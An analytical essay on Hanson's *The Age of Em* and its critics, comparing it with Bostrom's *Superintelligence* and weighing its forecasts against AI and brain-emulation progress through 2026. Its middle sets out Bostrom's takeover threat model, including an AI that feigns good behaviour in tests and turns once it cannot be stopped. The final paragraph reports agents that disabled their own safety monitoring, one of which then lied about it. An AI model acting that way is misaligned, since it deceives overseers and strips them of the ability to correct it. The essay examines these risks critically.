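Fuller instead compared how ems might treat humans to how humans treat other primates, since ems might change so much that they could no longer relate to human needs. Hanson replied that people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. His example was a Star Trek transporter, which seems to destroy a person in one place and rebuild them in another. He said that only about half of those who imagine stepping in think the person who comes out is them, but nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they were the person who went in. He concluded that ems should see humans as their own kind more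 readily than humans see ems that way, but conceded that with enough change ems could come to see humans more like animals.

### What competition would leave of a person

Writing on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander feared that even if ems began as ordinary people, competition would strip away everything that didn't help them work. He pointed out that existing drugs can suppress sexual desire and sharpen concentration. In an em, one could apply such effects to a single part of the brain, without harming a body, and restore a backup if something went wrong. An employer might also control the em's reward centres directly, so that it wanted nothing except its current task. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between that world and one in which mindless companies trade with one another forever.

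In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, and that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people build them. Since these habits evolved because they were useful, Hanson thought it made more sense to adapt them than to remove them. He added that Alexander, who had a demanding job and wrote many long essays, was just the kind of person an em economy would copy.

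The reply works less well for spurs, which do most of the work and end before they need a break. A spur that lasts an hour has little use for friendships at work. The em it was copied from still needs rest and company, so that em would still live something like a human life, but perhaps most working hours would not be part of such a life.

Hanson described his dispute with Alexander as a disagreement about value and wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's main claims. This overstated their agreement, because Alexander also disagreed about what ems would be like. He expected them to end up drugged "until they become effectively inhuman", which contradicts the book's chapters on love and clans. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and offered no long-term assurances.

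Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious or feel pain, so what happened to them hardly mattered to him. He complained that an author who was truly agnostic about their consciousness would have given half the book to biological humans, and he estimated that Hanson gave them about 2% (Caplan, 2016). Hanson said that very little happens to humans in the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since humans become fabulously rich almost overnight, and he wanted to know how many children they would have and what would happen to religion and politics. Hanson could have said more about these questions without settling whether ems are conscious.

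Baum objected that Hanson favoured creating ems without making a proper case for it, and quoted a passage proposing subsidies to speed their arrival. Hanson replied that he had tried not to take much of a position on the em world's overall value, but he didn't explain how the proposed subsidies fitted with that.

### Forecasting from standard theory

Poole doubted that anyone can study the future. Hanson replied that the point of a theory is to draw conclusions where there are no data. O'Connor asked whether today's theories would still hold in such a strange world, and thought it old-fashioned to expect male ems to prefer youthful good looks and female ems to prefer wealth and status. Hanson cited research that finds such differences across many cultures. That makes the differences more likely to persist in ems, but nobody in those cultures could choose their own body or edit their desires.

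Alexander examined one of Hanson's precedents for successful forecasting, a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins predicted life a century later, and judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected strawberries as large as apples. He also thought English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Alexander saw the same mistake in Hanson's assumption that competition will produce the best institutions.

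Like Alexander, Baum saw the forecast of prediction markets as a reflection of Hanson's own enthusiasm. He thought those passages seemed mainly designed to promote the idea today. Hanson answered that futurists routinely expect better machines but assume no improvement in social institutions, which makes little sense in a more competitive world. Hanson is probably right that some institutions would improve, but this gives no particular reason to expect prediction markets to be among the improvements.

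Baum also found some of the extrapolation strained. Hanson had supported his forecast of huge em cities with a popular article about Amazon's data centres, but large data centres don't imply large cities. Hanson replied with his argument about congestion, which is stronger, but the article is still a poor source for the forecast.

Sandberg was more interested in Hanson's decision to describe a single scenario in such detail. Each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. Hanson accepts this and puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he thinks the analysis would still be useful in similar scenarios. In the paperback, he put the chance that the analysis would be useful for understanding the real future at 5% or more, half the hardback's figure. He argued that if twenty books on the future are worth having,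 one of them can be about a 5% scenario.

Sandberg suggested changing the assumptions one at a time to find the smallest change that would transform the outcome, for example to find what it would take to make em lives precious. He also thought that Hanson spent too little effort showing that brain emulation is plausible.

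## How does the forecast compare with Bostrom's AI takeover, and how has it held up?

*The Age of Em* depends on ems arriving before any other kind of human-level AI, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is mainly about what could happen if another kind arrives first.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with an AI that is about as good as people at designing AI, so it can work on improving itself. In his model, its rate of improvement is the skilled effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once most of that effort comes from the AI, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless further improvements become harder just as quickly.

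Bostrom considers takeoffs lasting from minutes to decades, and thinks the slow ones are least likely. Speed matters because rival projects are often only months or a few years apart. If the leader goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, it will probably finish before the runner-up starts. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

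In the last part of his argument, Bostrom holds that a superintelligence need not care about people, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. In his best-known example, an AI built to make paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories. An AI might also behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers only when they could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be little evidence that it was safe.

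Bostrom treats brain emulation as another possible route to superintelligence. Early in his book, he cites Hanson's history of growth and notes that another jump in the growth rate of similar size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. Later, in a chapter on worlds with many competing powers, he uses Hanson's work on uploads to explain how copying them would push wages down to subsistence.

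Bostrom is gloomier than Hanson about that world. He compares human workers to American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. He grants that people, unlike horses, own capital and could become very rich from it, as Hanson hopes they will. But he fears that competition could eventually produce what he calls "a Disneyland without children", in which more efficient unconscious minds have replaced conscious ones.

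He also doubts that a world of ems would stay competitive. Hanson expects clans of copies to compete with one another, but the copies of one loyal person might coordinate so well that their clan came to dominate the rest. Ems might also build a superintelligent AI, which would bring back the original danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his own AI forecasts, made a similar point in a comment on Alexander's Slate Star Codex review. He thought the speed of ems would make safety work easier, but that fierce competition among them would make it harder to take the time for it.

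| | *Superintelligence* | *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of mind | Most likely a designed AI, whose goals may be unlike any person's | Copies of particular people, with human motives |
| Speed of change | Perhaps days or months from human level to far beyond it | Output doubles monthly, but minds change little |
| Winners | Probably one project, if the takeoff is fast | Many competing cities, firms and clans |
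| Main danger to humans | The AI takes control and uses the world for its own goal | Humans lose their wages and depend on ems to respect their property |

Both authors expect explosive growth, but they disagree about whether one project could keep it to itself.

### Hanson's case against foom

Hanson had been arguing about this since 2008, when he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might go from a small team's project to world domination very quickly. Hanson replied that growth usually spreads through an economy instead of staying with one inventor, because innovations leak out or their owners sell them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the debate as a book in 2013.

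The hardback mostly made fun of the idea. Hanson wrote that it "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius builds a genius AI that invents super-weapons in a secret laboratory and takes over the world. Alexander was "a little bit offended". He wrote that, without the villain, the scenario is that Google or a university builds an AI smart enough to edit its own source code, and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He thought this was no weirder than a civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two. He was right that the passage mocks the argument without answering it.

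Hanson makes a better case in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post he wrote after the paperback. Some technologies, such as air-conditioning, replace their rivals almost everywhere because they depend on one or a few key innovations. Others improve through many small innovations, and older methods survive beside them, as walking and building with wood have. Mental work is enormously varied, so Hanson expects machines to take it over gradually, as they did physical work. If one team found a few insights that let it build a system better than all others at nearly everything, that would be a far bigger single innovation than anyone has seen for a long time. He calls the idea "pretty crazy", though not impossible.

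Hanson applies the same reasoning to intelligence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. He says research on human uniqueness traces language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain rather than to a new architecture. Yudkowsky had used human evolution to argue the opposite, since fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that dominates the planet. The evidence fits both accounts. It suggests modest changes can have enormous effects, but human evolution was far too slow to show that one project could make all of them before its rivals caught up.

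### Which technology comes first?

Hanson expected cheap ems in roughly a century and thought other AI would still be less than halfway to human ability by then. Published surveys of AI researchers pointed to human-level AI in under 50 years. He preferred to ask experienced researchers informally how far their own fields had moved toward human ability in the past 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way.

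At that pace, the whole journey takes 200 to 400 years, and a century covers 25 to 50% of it. Alexander reported Hanson's conclusion as "at least 400 years", but that follows only from the slowest pace in that range.

Alexander's main complaint was that Hanson used different standards for AI and brain emulation. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers as potentially biased, but for emulation he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists for a date. Hanson also argued that increasing research funding usually speeds up progress much less than proportionately, but when Alexander looked up the source, it was a paper on government spending and crop yields.

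Alexander also argued that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. In 2016 nobody had convincingly emulated a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons, while other programs were beating chess grandmasters. He suspected that Hanson preferred ems because they kept people at the centre of the story, much as *Star Wars* has human pilots in starships that could surely fly themselves.

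Hanson never claimed to be sure that brain emulations would arrive before other human-level AI, and his stated odds changed in meaning as well as size. For the paperback, he halved his overall estimate to 5% and specified that it required that "something like brain emulations" be the first human-level machine intelligence and that he be mostly right about what followed. He did not change his 30% estimate, which was conditional on his assumptions, so the implied chance of those assumptions holding fell from about one in three to one in six.

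In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised the figure from 5% to 80%, but for a much easier claim, so he was not reversing his earlier estimate. Ems no longer had to come first, but they had to earn some share of world income once they became as cheap as a median human worker, and the book had to be a useful guide to that period. Hanson thought the book would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10% of income. He offered to bet at even odds, but left the share of income, X, and the number of economic doublings, D, unspecified, so anyone taking the bet would first have had to agree on both.

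Hanson was optimistic because he expected ems to win back jobs from other software. He thought the brain's software was far better integrated than artificial software, which people build from separate modules and which decays as they modify it. His description of artificial software was fair for most software at the time. It fits today's leading AI less well, because developers train large networks instead of writing each skill as a separate module.

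### Where AI and emulation stand at the end of 2026

At the pace Hanson's experts described, AI would have covered only another 2.5 to 5% of the distance to human ability in the ten years since the book came out. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). In mathematics, djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

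These results are very hard to reconcile with a wait of two to four centuries for human-level AI, even allowing for their limits. Scoring 50% on a test doesn't mean AI is halfway to human ability, and professionals still did better on most of the freelance projects.

Emulation has also advanced, from a much lower base. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field 17 years after the roadmap Hanson relied on. They define an emulation more strictly than he does, requiring it to reproduce the brain's outputs by reproducing the internal processes that cause them. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary left out.

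By their account, researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals, including the nematode and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the nematode to about $100 for larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

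That cost could fall a great deal, partly because AI now does much of the tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that having people check a mouse brain's wiring diagram would cost $7–21 billion, while taking the images would cost $200–300 million. Zanichelli and colleagues say newer AI methods cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. Better AI may therefore bring ems closer, whereas Hanson assumed ems would arrive before advanced AI.

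An em needs cell models as well as a wiring diagram, and researchers can't yet reliably infer how a cell behaves from its structure. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying the result to larger brains.

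Researchers published the nematode's wiring diagram in 1986 but still can't emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to do so.

In March 2026 the chief executive of a start-up, Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating beside a flickering brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result, in which the team joined an existing model of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons to an existing model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes simulated sensations to the brain model and uses the activity of a few neurons to make the body walk, turn, groom or feed.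 The neurons are highly simplified, learning is largely missing, and the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why neuroscientists objected. The body model came with controllers that could make it walk and groom. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to coordinate such movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Replacing the brain with a short list of rules, such as "if dust, groom", would have produced much the same video. The video is therefore not evidence that anyone has emulated a fly, though the project may still be a useful research platform.

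Hanson's timeline of about a century for ems is still defensible. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a shorter one, calling human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". Hanson's mistake was to underestimate how fast other AI would advance. For ems to come first now, other AI would have to stall for decades just short of human ability. People interested in emulation have begun to ask instead, as in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, whether ems could arrive in time to make the development of superintelligence safer.

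### What Hanson has said since

Hanson advises Eon, but he didn't endorse its announcement. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he reposted a complaint by Kenneth Hayworth, another adviser and the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Hanson has also kept speaking about ems, in his 2026 talk on the book and in a 2023 workshop talk called "What if Cheap Emulations?", which is listed on the Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson* page.

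He discussed other AI in Hanson (2023), *AI risk, again*, a post prompted by the alarm over ChatGPT. In the passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects the world economy to enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which it may double every few months or faster. He thinks the most likely cause is AI, perhaps as brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". He kept the book's forecast of explosive growth but no longer tied it to ems. His timeline of a few centuries already looked slow in 2023 and looks slower now.

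### Does one AI take over?

Hanson could be wrong about which technology comes first and still be right that no single project will outgrow the rest of the world. So far, the race looks more like the one he described. Several companies have models of similar ability, and others catch up quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best model that anyone can download about three months behind the best closed ones. This estimate compares only released models, so it could miss a larger lead inside a laboratory.

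The way AI improved fits Hanson's account less well. He expected many specialised tools to accumulate slowly. Instead, developers found that one general approach, training large networks on huge amounts of data, works for writing, programming and proving theorems. That was a bigger single advance than his theory suggested, but its benefits spread to many firms.

A three-month gap is reassuring only if a takeoff lasts longer than that. Bostrom's argument concerns the stage when AI does most of the work of improving itself, and a small lead could grow quickly. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil is among those who expect full automation to take longer. Such an explosion could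 involve many companies, as Hanson would expect, so the 20% is not an estimate of the chance that one AI takes over.

Hanson is also less worried than Bostrom about AIs that work against their owners. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he and Hanania discuss why people shouldn't worry much about the principal-agent problem, the risk that someone hired to do a job will pursue other ends. Some recent evidence points the other way. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. As far as anyone knows, neither agent was trying to take over the world, but Bostrom's argument requires only an AI that evades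 control in pursuit of some other goal and is capable enough to succeed.
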